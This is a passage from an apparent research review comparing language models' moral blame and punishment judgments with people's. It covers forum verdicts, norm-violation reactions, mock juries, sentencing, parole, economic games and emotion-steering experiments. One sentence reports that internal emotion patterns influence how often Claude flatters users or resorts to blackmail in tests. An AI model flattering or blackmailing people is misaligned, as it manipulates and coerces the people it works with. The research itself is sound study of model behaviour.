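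Models can also be lenient toward people other than the user. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared how models and people judged patients who smoked, drank, took drugs or ate badly. Models that reason before answering held patients about as responsible for this behavior as people did, and models that don't reason held them less responsible. Both kinds were much less willing than people to say that patients were at fault. This may be because "fault" sounds more like an accusation than "responsible". Developers may also have trained models to be careful about illness and addiction, so models might not treat Peter as kindly as they treated these patients.

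Stereotypes about the speaker may also make models harsher toward some people and milder toward others. In their earlier test, Cheng, Yu and colleagues found that, among posters the forum had faulted, models more often cleared those who mentioned a husband or boyfriend than those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend. The forum's own verdicts showed a weaker form of this tendency, so models may be repeating and strengthening a pattern of blame from their training text.

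The amount of detail could explain much of the difference, even if the models have no bias toward the speaker. Kirgis's scenes are a sentence long and give no reason for what the person did. The AITA posts in Li and colleagues' test average about 430 words, and most narrators probably use some of them to justify themselves. Malle's account implies that a person's reasons affect blame more than they affect wrongness. A model that gives weight to every stated reason would therefore blame narrators less. Li and colleagues' preliminary analysis supports this explanation, since the models seemed to give practical justifications more weight than people did.

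A researcher could separate these explanations by describing Peter's act in one sentence and in a full page, and having Peter, Anna or an uninvolved colleague tell the longer story. Models and a representative sample of people would rate how wrong the act was and how much Peter was to blame. The existing studies differ in the question, the narrator, the length and the human sample all at once.

### What a forum can't stand in for

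Forum voters are not a representative sample of the public, since they choose to spend time judging strangers and mostly hold Western views. Some critics consider them too harsh, while others point out how often they side with the poster. The forum's verdicts alone can't show whether voters blame people more or less than the public would on reflection. If they blame people more, a model that is more lenient than the forum could be closer to the public's considered judgments, but if they blame people less, the model is even further from those judgments than it is from the forum's.

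Li and colleagues used top-rated posts going back to 2018, many of which are probably in the models' training data along with the replies. A model that had memorized a verdict would tend to repeat it, which should make models seem closer to the forum than they are. The gap in leniency could therefore be larger on new posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025 to reduce this problem, but they studied how models' verdicts change, not how well those verdicts match the forum's.

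Finally, a model's agreement with the majority doesn't show whether it reflects how divided people are. Suppose 60 percent of people blame a poster. A model that blames the poster every time agrees perfectly with the majority, but it is harsher than people are overall, because 40 percent of them wouldn't blame the poster. If only 40 percent of people blame the poster, a model that always sides with the majority is too lenient. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared the full range of human and model judgments on real dilemmas and found that models matched people closely when most people agreed. Li and colleagues kept only posts with a clear verdict, so their results provide little evidence about conflicts that divide people.

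## Punishment: what models expect and recommend for wrongdoers

Studies disagree about whether models punish more harshly than people, and the answer depends on the task. When someone breaks an everyday norm, models predict and recommend more sanctions than people do. In mock trials, parole cases, economic games and decisions about medical care, models have mostly been milder. In sentencing, the clearest difference is that models' answers vary less than people's.

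### "Would" and "should" in everyday cases

The main evidence of harshness comes from NormReact, a dataset that Rai and colleagues built to compare models with people. It contains 450 situations from Reddit in which someone breaks a norm. In one, a man wears his friend's and brother's underwear. The researchers recruited 871 Americans online, and each rated three situations. Participants found only 73 percent of the situations morally wrong, so many were minor or debatable.

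For each situation, participants said what onlookers *would* do and what they *should* do, answering separately for family and close friends, more distant contacts such as coworkers, and strangers. The possible answers were to do nothing, gossip, confront the person verbally or physically, inform an authority, stay away from the person, praise the act or celebrate it.

A "would" answer is a prediction of how people will treat a wrongdoer, while a "should" answer is a recommendation for how to treat him. Someone might predict that Peter's coworkers would gossip about him for weeks, but think one of them should talk to him instead. If a model overestimates the gossip, it is wrong about the coworkers but hasn't judged Peter too harshly.

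People expected onlookers to do less when they knew the wrongdoer less well. "Do nothing" made up 22 percent of the reactions they expected from family and close friends, 38 percent from coworkers and acquaintances, and 60 percent from strangers. Verbal or physical confrontation made up 35, 12.5 and 8 percent, respectively. Rai and colleagues explain that strangers have less standing to intervene, and that confronting someone they don't know would itself break a norm.

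The feelings people expected followed the opposite pattern, with anger, contempt and disgust making up 47 percent of the emotions they expected from family and close friends and 65 percent of those they expected from strangers. People therefore seem to expect a typical stranger to disapprove but say nothing. A web corpus records very little of that silence, so a model trained on it could learn that strangers disapprove without learning that they usually keep quiet.

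Rai and colleagues put the same questions to six models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are closed models, while GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B are open models that anyone can download. Overall, the models predicted sanctions where people expected onlookers to do nothing, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. The open models overpredicted gossip among coworkers and acquaintances by up to 66 percent, making a moderately common reaction the dominant one. For strangers, the closed models and GPT-OSS came closer to people's answers and predicted inaction more often.

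When asked what onlookers should do rather than what they would do, the models switched from gossip to verbal confrontation. People also thought onlookers should gossip less than they do, but still preferred restraint. Rai and colleagues describe the models' switch as an escalation from indirect to direct punishment. One could also see confrontation as the fairer choice, since a coworker who speaks to Peter directly gives him a chance to explain. Even so, the models recommended intervening in many cases where people would have left the matter alone.

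The models also linked emotion to punishment more tightly than people did. In people's answers, a sanction became gradually more likely as the onlooker's emotion grew stronger, whereas in several models' answers a moderately strong emotion already made a sanction almost certain, especially among acquaintances and strangers. The models' answers also included less shame and guilt, which people expected the wrongdoer's family and close friends to feel to some degree. These emotions made up about 19 percent of the total in people's answers but only 4 to 11 percent in the models'. Rai and colleagues say that shame and guilt can move family and friends to make amends or talk to the wrongdoer privately, rather than punish.

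### One of the six models was not especially harsh

The open models rated the acts as more wrong than people did. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched people's ratings, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the acts as significantly less wrong.

Claude also differed from the others in how often it expected strangers to condemn someone. Of the condemning reactions it predicted, 80 percent matched the majority of raters (its precision), and it predicted 73 percent of those the raters expected (its recall). Llama 4 Scout had a precision of 69 percent and a recall of 96 percent. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of condemning reactions a model predicted for each one the raters expected, which is 0.96 / 0.69 = 1.39 for Llama and 0.73 / 0.80 = 0.91 for Claude. Llama therefore predicted about 39 percent more condemning reactions than the raters did, and Claude about 9 percent fewer. The two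 models have almost the same combined accuracy score, which hides this difference.

All six models presumably learned from large amounts of web text, so outrage in that text doesn't easily explain why they differ. The three open models were small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware, and a cruder grasp of social situations may explain some of their harshness. Differences in post-training could also be responsible.

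### How strong is the evidence from NormReact?

The participants gave 871 × 3 = 2,613 sets of answers, or about six for each situation. That is enough for the overall averages, because chance would typically shift a figure of 60 percent by only about one percentage point. But it is too few to settle individual cases. If 60 percent of people would expect strangers to do nothing in some situation, a majority of three raters would still expect a sanction 35 percent of the time. Some of the models' apparent mistakes on single situations may therefore be mistakes in the human labels.

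The list of answers also favors sanctions, which Rai and colleagues count as five of the eight options (gossip, the two kinds of confrontation, informing an authority and staying away). A model that chose at random would pick a sanction 62.5 percent of the time, while people expected sanctions from strangers in at most 40 percent of cases. A model that was merely unsure would therefore look punitive on this test, although the models clearly weren't choosing at random.

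Another limit is that NormReact's situations come from Reddit, and the models were probably trained on threads in which strangers reacted to similar stories. If so, NormReact is likely to bring out whatever harshness the models learned there, and they might respond less harshly to wrongs that people rarely discuss on forums.

Rai and colleagues used only one wording for their questions. They expect their results to hold for other wordings because the models' answers changed systematically with social distance. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the form of a prompt can change models' verdicts a great deal.

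The participants' forecasts may also be wrong because, as Rai and colleagues point out, people tend to overestimate how readily others enforce norms. If so, real onlookers would be even more restrained than the participants expected, and the models' forecasts would be further from the truth than the comparison suggests. A user who asks a chatbot how friends will react to a mistake might be led to expect anger that doesn't come. If enough people got such answers, they could come to believe that their communities are more punitive than they are.

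Models' answers also vary less than people's, which can make a common reaction such as gossip look nearly universal. But this can't explain the results for strangers. People's most common answer in those cases was to do nothing, so a model that always gave that answer would have predicted too little punishment.

NormReact doesn't measure how severe a punishment is. A quiet word with the wrongdoer and a public shouting match both count as verbal confrontation, and informing an authority could lead to a warning or to dismissal. The results show that models expect and recommend reactions too often, not that they would choose heavier penalties.

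### Models recommend more than they expect

A model can give very different answers about what people do and what is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests this with cases in which a witness to a crime has to decide whether to report it. The crimes range from shoving someone in a hallway to a beating that requires hospital care, and the offenders range from strangers to members of the witness's family. Six models answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

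All six models rated reporting as right in nearly every case, with median rates above 90 percent. They predicted that people would report far less often, especially when the offender was a friend or relative. In one example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that it was right to report a best friend for burglary, but predicted that loyalty would stop people from doing so. The models' answers about what they themselves would do were closer to what they rated as right than to what they expected of people.

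In this study, the models look fairly lenient when they forecast what will happen to wrongdoers but strict when they recommend what should happen, so a score that combined the two would be a poor measure of either. Only four people judged a sample of the cases, too few to establish whether the models recommend reporting more often than the public would. They may well do so for minor wrongs, since many people would hesitate to report their brother for shoving someone in a hallway.

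### Fewer guilty verdicts

Juries in criminal trials usually decide whether a defendant is convicted and therefore punished, but not how severe the punishment is. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier mock-jury experiment, using GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as jurors. The human jurors in the original experiment were 752 university students, according to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?*.

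The models read 24 versions of an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial. The versions differed in the defendant's race, his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five), and how long the accuser had waited to report the assault (5, 20 or 35 years). Each model judged each version 32 times, for a total of 2,304 responses.

The models voted to convict in 21 percent of their responses, compared with 49 percent for the students. But the models' average estimate of the probability of guilt was higher, at about 64 percent compared with 59 percent for the students. The models were more lenient because their threshold for convicting was higher.

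A rough calculation puts the students' cutoff for convicting just below a 60 percent probability of guilt and the models' cutoff at about 74 percent. It assumes that the probabilities follow a bell curve and that every juror convicts above a fixed cutoff. With the students' cutoff, the models would have convicted about 63 percent of the time. American criminal law requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so the models' stricter standard is arguably closer to the legal one.

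The models' estimates also varied much less than the students'. The models' standard deviations ranged from 2.7 percentage points for Claude to 11.8 for o1-preview, while the students' ranged from 22 to 32, depending on the version of the case.

Before giving a verdict, the models answered nine questions, such as how credible the accuser was. These questions don't seem to explain their leniency, because GPT-4o and Claude had convicted only 26 percent of the time in a pilot study without the questions.

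Additional accusers had by far the largest effect on the verdicts. The odds of a guilty verdict were 18 times higher with five accusers than with one. The students had also convicted more often when there were several accusers. Five separate accusations of assault are real evidence of a pattern. But a model that also counted five hundred comments about the same joke as evidence, when they only repeat one accusation, would be easy to push toward excessive punishment.

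Neither the students nor the models chose a punishment, so these results don't rule out that models that rarely convict would still want long prison terms for the people found guilty.

### Closer to the judges' average

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the paper treats as a sign of accuracy.

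A model can be close to the average and still be consistently biased. Suppose five judges impose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years for the same crime. Their average is 8 years, and each judge is 2.4 years away from it on average. A model that always imposes 10 years is only 2 years away, so it scores as more accurate than the judges even though every sentence it imposes is 2 years above their average. This measure therefore can't show whether the models in the study were harsher or milder than the judges.

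*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study, is more informative about severity. It tested whether models could reproduce the courts' sentences in real criminal cases. The models ranked the cases much as the courts had, and their sentences were about as severe. A model that had learned an exaggerated idea of punishment from angry comments should have done worse. But the task was to imitate judges, and a model could correctly predict a court's sentence yet recommend a different one if asked for its own opinion.

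Both studies use court practice as their standard, which may be harsher or milder than the public's considered judgments. A model that matches the courts on average can still be too harsh toward some groups. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hofmann and others, in which models recommended harsher punishments for defendants who spoke African American English than for speakers of Standard American English.

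Models may also respond differently than judges do to the facts that make judges merciful. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o, but sympathy didn't, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Such a model would tend to be harsher than these judges toward sympathetic defendants and milder toward unsympathetic ones, though its average severity could still match theirs.

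Models appear milder than courts in decisions about early release. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026) compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with the actual decisions in 150 Israeli cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offenses. The models agreed with the decision-makers in 56 to 68 percent of cases, not much more than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses if the only options were release and refusal. Their recommendations consistently leaned toward rehabilitation for all three kinds of offense. The study was a small pilot, but one would expect the opposite from models that had learned to favor making offenders suffer.

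### Rewards instead of fines

Researchers can use economic games to observe what models do when punishing someone reduces the punisher's own payoff. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a shared pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven players were in the same group, a player got back only 1.6 / 7 ≈ 0.23 tokens for each token contributed. A selfish player would therefore contribute nothing and share in what the others put in. But if everyone contributed everything, each player would end up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

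Before contributing, players chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Those in the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens to keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the other player one token, while each token spent on punishment took three away.

People who played a similar game in 2006 punished more than they rewarded, with a punishment-to-reward ratio of 1.66. Every model rewarded more than it punished. GPT-4o never punished anyone, and the ratio was 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.06 for Llama 3.3 70B. Some reasoning models had higher ratios, up to 0.88.

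The models may have punished less partly because fewer players deserved it. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B had no free riders, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define as players who contribute at most 5 tokens. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, similarly found that Qwen 2.5 models' contributions in another public goods game stayed level or rose over the rounds, while people's declined. A lack of offenders can't be the whole explanation, though, because half of the players using o1-preview were free riders and its ratio was still only 0.08.

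Punishment also reduces the group's total wealth in this game. It takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, so the group loses four, while a reward only moves one token from one player to another. A model could therefore favor rewards to preserve the group's wealth, even if it judged free riders as harshly as people do.

More reasoning didn't make the models gentler. The ratio for o3-mini rose from 0.22 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.71 at the middle and 0.88 at the highest. The ratio doesn't measure each player's total punishment, because a player who gives many rewards can have a low ratio and still punish often.

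The game is a poor model of a pile-on. Players who punish free riders have lost money because of them, unlike the observers in a third-party punishment game. Players also learn only how many tokens someone contributed, so they see no description of the act that could provoke anger.

### Refusing to help a wrongdoer

People can also punish someone by withholding help. Suppose Peter's laptop breaks the day before a deadline, and a coworker who knows what he did to Anna refuses to lend him one. An observer might think the refusal was petty, or that Peter deserved it.

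In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions in which one person helps another or refuses to. Each description included whether the person who needed help had a good or bad reputation, and the models had to call the potential helper good or bad. When the person in need had a good reputation, all but one of the models tended to call those who helped good and those who refused bad. The models' judgments varied widely when that person had a bad reputation.

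Researchers who study cooperation distinguish four norms for such cases.

| Norm | Helping a bad person is | Refusing to help a bad person is |
|---|---|---|
| Image Score | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good |
| Stern Judging | bad | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |

Under Image Score, the coworker was wrong to refuse to help Peter. Simple Standing allows the refusal, and Stern Judging requires it. Under Shunning, the coworker would be wrong whether they helped Peter or refused.

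Most of the models fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, so they approved of people who helped wrongdoers. In most model families, newer and larger versions moved toward Simple Standing. They became more willing to excuse people who punish wrongdoers, but they didn't condemn those who show mercy. Llama 3.3 70B was the main exception, with judgments close to Stern Judging. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B often disapproved of people who helped someone with a bad reputation.

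Asking a model for empathy can make it more lenient or stricter, depending on the model. When Pires and colleagues asked models to consider what they would have done in the helper's place, Phi-4 became more accepting of refusals, while Llama 3.1 8B and, to a lesser degree, Gemini 1.5 Pro moved toward Shunning.

The researchers also simulated populations in which everyone adopts the same norm, to see how often people would help each other. When everyone agreed on each person's reputation, people helped about 96 percent of the time under Stern Judging, 75 percent under Simple Standing, 51 percent under Image Score and 24 percent under Shunning. But when people formed their own opinions and didn't share them, Llama 3.3 70B's strict norm led to almost no cooperation, because a refusal that seems justified to one observer seems selfish to another, who may then refuse to help in turn. Whether strictness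 does any good therefore depends on how well people agree about who did wrong, and people on the internet often disagree about that.

The study shows that models can differ greatly in how they treat wrongdoers even when they agree about everyone else. No people judged the same descriptions, so it can't show whether the models are harsher or milder than the public.

### Blame without consequences

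The kidney experiments in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* test whether a model that holds someone responsible also recommends that the person bear the consequences. Two patients need a transplant, but only one kidney is available. One patient has a history of unhealthy behavior, such as heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness, and the other does not.

Models and people rated the patient almost equally responsible for the unhealthy behavior, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. But most people gave the kidney to the patient who was less to blame, while the models usually chose random selection. The models also described a decision based on the patient's behavior as unfair.

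Letting the models reason for longer widened the gap. Most model families then held the patient more responsible but, if anything, favored a random choice more strongly. The models also paid more attention than people did to whether the patient could have known about the health risks, and held patients who had no access to that information much less responsible. The models considered the patient's responsibility before deciding not to act on it, so their leniency was not careless.

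People may have had reasons other than blame for their choice, such as expecting a transplant to do less good for a patient who still drinks heavily. The models' choices may also be at least as defensible as people's. As the paper notes, ethical frameworks for scarce medical resources emphasize equal treatment, the greatest benefit and the needs of the worst off. A model that had learned those principles might choose at random, regardless of how it judged the patient's drinking.

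### Harsher about everyday wrongs, milder about grave penalties

Sorting the results by task shows where models' harshness appears.

| Task | Models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Predicting how onlookers would react to an everyday wrong | Harsher: more gossip and confrontation |
| Recommending how onlookers should react | Harsher: more confrontation, less restraint |
| Reaching a verdict in a mock trial | Milder and more uniform: fewer convictions |
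| Sentencing an offender | More uniform: close to the judges' average |
| Recommending parole | Milder: more emphasis on rehabilitation |
| Rewarding or punishing players in a game | Milder: less punishment relative to reward |
| Allocating a kidney | Milder: usually a random choice |

The results may differ because each task resembles a different kind of text. People discuss everyday wrongs on forums, while much of the writing about trials and transplants comes from lawyers, judges and doctors. If models learn from each kind of text how its writers treat wrongdoers, angry forum threads could make them too harsh in everyday conflicts like Peter's without affecting how they judge court cases or allocate kidneys.

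The severity of the sanctions could also explain this pattern. Gossip and confrontation are mild, whereas a conviction can send someone to prison and a patient who doesn't get a kidney may die. Models may recommend mild sanctions freely and avoid severe ones, perhaps because developers train them to be careful when a mistake could do serious harm. If so, a model might often tell Peter's coworkers to confront him but rarely recommend firing him.

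The models' age is another possible explanation. The mock-jury and public goods experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, while NormReact tested much newer ones. A current model might convict more often than GPT-4o did, or reward less.

Even mild sanctions can add up if models recommend them too uniformly. Suppose thirty coworkers hear what Peter did. About four would confront him, going by participants' expectations in NormReact. But if all thirty asked the same chatbot what to do, and it told each of them that someone should speak to him, Peter could face thirty confrontations over one report.

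## Anger and attributed malice: does model harshness resemble outrage?

If models learned to punish from outraged text, their harshness should resemble outrage. They should punish more when anger is involved. The severity of the wrong should make little difference, since people in a pile-on may call someone a disgrace as readily for a tactless joke as for a crime. Models should also be quick to assume bad motives, for example that Peter schemed to humiliate Anna.

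Even if a model's harshness resembles outrage, it may not come from outraged text, because models could also learn how angry people behave from novels or psychology papers. If the harshness doesn't resemble outrage, other explanations become more likely, but outraged text could still be the cause. For example, a model could learn from angry threads that people like Peter get fired, and then recommend firing him in a calm tone.

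So far the resemblance is partial. In one large experiment, models' punishments were closely tied to the emotions they reported, but a simple rule about fairness could explain most of their choices. Models also attribute malice less often than people do, which is evidence against the resemblance.

### Paying to punish an unfair split

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in a third-party punishment game. Two players have earned 30 points together, and the first player decides how to divide them. The split is either equal or favors the first player, from 16:14 up to 20:10. An observer with 10 points can accept the split and keep them all, or give up a set number of points, from 0 to 9, to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. The second player's share stays the same.

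Each participant played 60 rounds, one for every combination of six splits and ten prices, with new players each time. They rated how pleasant and how intense their emotion was, on scales from −100 to 100, after seeing the split and again after choosing.

In all, 1,159 adults took part, 1,017 of them in the main study. The researchers also ran four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) 1,017 times each, giving each run the profile of one human participant, including age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires. They counted each run as a separate agent, so the 4,068 agents come from only four models.

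All four models punished far more often than people. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high as people's for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished in 20 percent of rounds, o3-mini would punish in about 75 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in about 92 percent.

People punished more often as the split became more unfair, while the models' punishment rate jumped between 15:15 and 16:14 and then stayed about as high through 20:10. At 16:14, the first player has taken one point more than a fair share, and the punishment takes away all 16. Observers could not choose a milder penalty, so the game measures how readily someone punishes but not how severe a punishment they would prefer.

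After unfair splits, the models also reported more negative emotions than people did, by 19 to 48 points. The table shows the correlation between negative emotion and punishment and, on a scale the researchers calculated, how strongly a higher price discouraged punishment.

| | Negative emotion and punishment | Restraint from price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| o3-mini | 0.73 | 0.23 |
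| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | −0.14 |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to the cost of punishing more like people do, while GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. But the reasoning models also had the strongest link between emotion and punishment. Rai and colleagues found a similarly strong link in NormReact.

A strong correlation between emotion and punishment doesn't mean that emotion caused the harshness. GPT-3.5 had the weakest correlation of the four models, yet its odds of punishing were about three times those of o3-mini, which had the strongest. The profiles may also have produced part of the correlation. One of the questionnaires measured how strongly a person reacts to seeing injustice, so an agent with a high score might have reported more anger and punished more simply to fit its role.

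The models' weak response to price is also hard to interpret, because they had nothing to lose. They were only told that they had points, whereas people could keep the money. The stakes for people were still small, since a point was worth 0.01 yuan and the highest price came to about one US cent.

### A fairness rule would produce the same choices

A model that follows the rule that equal splits are fine and any unequal split deserves punishment would start punishing at 16:14, punish no more often at 20:10 and mostly ignore the price of punishing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models default to a learned rule of this kind, as if the game had a correct answer.

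The rule requires no outrage, and it arguably fits the choices better than anger does, since people's anger in such games normally grows with the unfairness, as their punishments did in this one. But a crowd that condemns everything equally would also produce a flat line, so we can't tell from the flat line alone whether the model is following a rule or has learned to pile on.

The rule might come from text that condemns selfishness or from research on the game itself. Economists have studied this game for more than twenty years, and a model trained on text about it will have learned that observers often punish unfair players. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) raises this possibility for the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of some money and rejecting the offer leaves both with nothing. It suggests that models may reproduce people's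 emotional reactions in that game partly because so much has been written about those reactions.

One way to test for a memorized pattern is to change the game so that the familiar behavior is no longer the best strategy. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with 12 open models. In its version of the ultimatum game, a player who rejected an offer received 40 of the 100 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Only one model, the only one trained for reasoning, set its threshold at 40. Two others moved their threshold part of the way there, and two moved it in the wrong direction. Three had no threshold, and one set it where people usually do in the original game.

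The last model may have been repeating a known result, but the others don't fit a single explanation. Someone who rejects a low offer is also taking revenge for receiving it, so rejections are only indirect evidence about observers. The study does show that a model can reject unfair offers without responding sensibly to the stakes.

### Different models, different punishments

How much models punish in the third-party game depends heavily on the model and on details of the experiment. In an earlier study, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same game with five models and 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 punished unfair splits at a high rate no matter how much punishing cost. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often as people did on average, and Qwen 2.5 rarely punished anyone.

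GPT-3.5 therefore looked normal in one study and extremely punitive in the other, although the two studies shared some authors. The studies used different agent profiles and different groups of people, and either difference could have changed the comparison. An explanation based on outraged training text would have to account for why such changes matter so much, and why Qwen 2.5 learned so little from text that presumably also included plenty of condemnation.

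*Outraged AI* tested four models released between January 2024 and May 2025, and much more capable models have since replaced them. Current models might well punish less indiscriminately, since the reasoning models in the study were more sensitive to the price of punishing than the others. Bin Tareaf's experiments are more recent, but they cover open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

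In another recent study, models often punished players who had done nothing wrong. Teo let Qwen 2.5 models pay to punish each other in a public goods game. Players who contributed more to the shared pool tended to receive more punishment, except from the 32-billion-parameter version, which tended to punish those who contributed little.

People sometimes punish generous players too, and one explanation is that they are retaliating for earlier punishment. The models weren't retaliating, since where the pattern was strongest, it appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. This is harsh, but it doesn't look like anger at a wrong, and punishing generous players is the opposite of what a fairness rule would require.

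### What a model's report of anger means

When a model reports an emotion of −70, it generates that number as text, just as it generates its other answers, so the number isn't evidence that the model is angry. It may reflect what the model predicts an observer with a certain profile would say.

Text about emotion can still affect a model's later decisions. When Liu and colleagues ran the game again without the questions about emotion, people and models both punished less. Asking about emotions roughly doubled the odds of punishment for people and for o3-mini, and raised them more than fivefold for DeepSeek-R1.

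Participants had reported their emotions by clicking on a grid, so the researchers had a separate group mark the answers to simple sums on the same grid. The group that reported emotions punished more, so using the grid didn't cause the effect in people.

The experiment doesn't seem to rule out the possibility that models merely inherited the link between emotion and punishment from their training text, although Liu and colleagues argue that it does. Once a model has written that it feels terrible about a split, those words are part of the text it has to continue. If people in the training text usually punish after saying such things, a model that predicts text well will make punishment more likely. The experiment shows that emotional text makes these models more punitive, which is what one would expect if they had inherited the link.

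*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) also gives direct evidence that a model's reports can fail to match its internal activity. It describes experiments that added patterns associated with various emotions to the internal activity of Llama and Qwen models. With the added pattern, 90 to 100 percent of Llama's completions contained words that matched the emotion. But when Qwen had to choose between anger and fear, adding the anger pattern reduced how often it chose anger, from 59 to 48 percent of trials.

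Models have internal patterns that correspond to emotions, whether or not their output mentions those emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, identified such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having it write short stories about characters who each felt one of 171 emotions. They then checked which patterns were active just before Claude answered a user. One message came from someone in Anna's position, whose coworker had taken credit for their work for months and had just been promoted for it. This message activated the patterns for anger and love, though all eleven other messages in the test also activated the pattern for love.

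The anger pattern could have represented the user's anger. Sofroniew and colleagues found that these patterns track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, rather than consistently tracking one character's emotions. The patterns do affect Claude's behavior, including its preferences and how often it flatters users or resorts to blackmail in tests. The researchers call them functional emotions and stress that they don't imply Claude feels anything. The experiments didn't measure whether the anger pattern made Claude harsher toward the coworker, which would have been more direct evidence about outrage.

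### Making a model angry

Tak and colleagues measured whether anger makes models recommend harsher punishments. They made models "angry" either by telling them in the prompt to take on the emotion or by steering, which means adding a pattern associated with anger to a model's internal activity while it writes its answer.

The models then read short cases of negligence or wrongdoing. In one, a used-car salesman sells a car that he knows has a hidden defect, and the customer later pays $1,000 to repair it. The models rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the person should be blamed and that the punishment should be severe. Qwen3, a small reasoning model, recommended harsher punishment in the anger condition, as people did in the experiments by Lerner and colleagues.

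The effect varied across models. Steering toward anger tended to increase blame and punishment when models could reason before answering, but when they couldn't, the effect sometimes disappeared or reversed. Versions of Olmo 3 responded weakly or inconsistently to prompts about anger but more strongly to steering.

Anger also affected some decisions differently in models than in people. Angry people tend to recommend less public assistance for someone in financial trouble, but many of the models recommended more. Tak and colleagues suspect that the anger pattern mixes personal anger with moral outrage or compassion, so it may partly represent anger on behalf of the person in need.

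When Tak and colleagues induced strong disgust in models, the models condemned acts more overall, but they still condemned more harmful acts more strongly. In the punishment game, punishment stayed flat as the wrongs got worse. This difference may be because Tak's models could give ratings from 1 to 5, while those in the game had to choose between full punishment and none.

These experiments show that anger can make a model harsher, but not that anger causes the harshness of a model that nobody has made angry. A more informative experiment would reduce the activity associated with anger in an ordinary model and check whether the model became more lenient. If its recommendations for Peter stayed the same, anger would be an unlikely explanation for them.

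### When the person being judged is emotional

Models also respond to the emotions of the person they are judging. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) added an emotion to each of 4,678 situations from AITA on which people tend to disagree. For example, one version read "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" and another read "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy." Seven models rated how acceptable the act was, from 1 to 7.

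Positive emotions raised most models' ratings of how acceptable the act was. Negative emotions often lowered the ratings, though two models rated the act slightly more acceptable on average. The effect was largest in Qwen3 8B, whose ratings rose by 1.21 points with positive emotions and fell by 1.15 with negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings changed by 0.12 and 0.24 points, and Gemini 3 Flash's changed about as little.

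The type of emotion also mattered. Anger and disgust lowered the ratings, but remorse raised them, so Peter would probably get a milder verdict from these models if he said he felt bad about what he did. An outraged person might instead dismiss his apology.

Saim and Jiang suggest that models absorb such associations from emotional discussions online, but they didn't test this. They also asked four people to rate 100 of the situations. On average, these people found the acts slightly more acceptable when a negative emotion was added, perhaps because they saw the emotion as a sign of difficult circumstances. Four people are too few to show how the public would respond, but their ratings don't support the idea that the models simply copied a common human reaction.

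### Models suspect malice less often than people

Outraged people often assume the worst about someone's motives, which makes that person seem more to blame. Two studies by overlapping teams found that models do the opposite when they judge a whistleblower.

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The physician either keeps quiet or reports the fraud within the hospital, to the authorities or to a newspaper. Five models and two groups of 125 and 742 people rated the physician's motives and moral character on scales from 1 to 6.

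The models broadly agreed with people about which choices reflected well on the physician. But they rated his wish to harm or embarrass the colleague 1.07 points lower than people did, his self-interest 0.91 points lower, and his wish to help others 1.13 points higher. When the physician reported the fraud instead of staying silent, people saw more hostility in him, by 0.66 points in the smaller group. The models' hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently.

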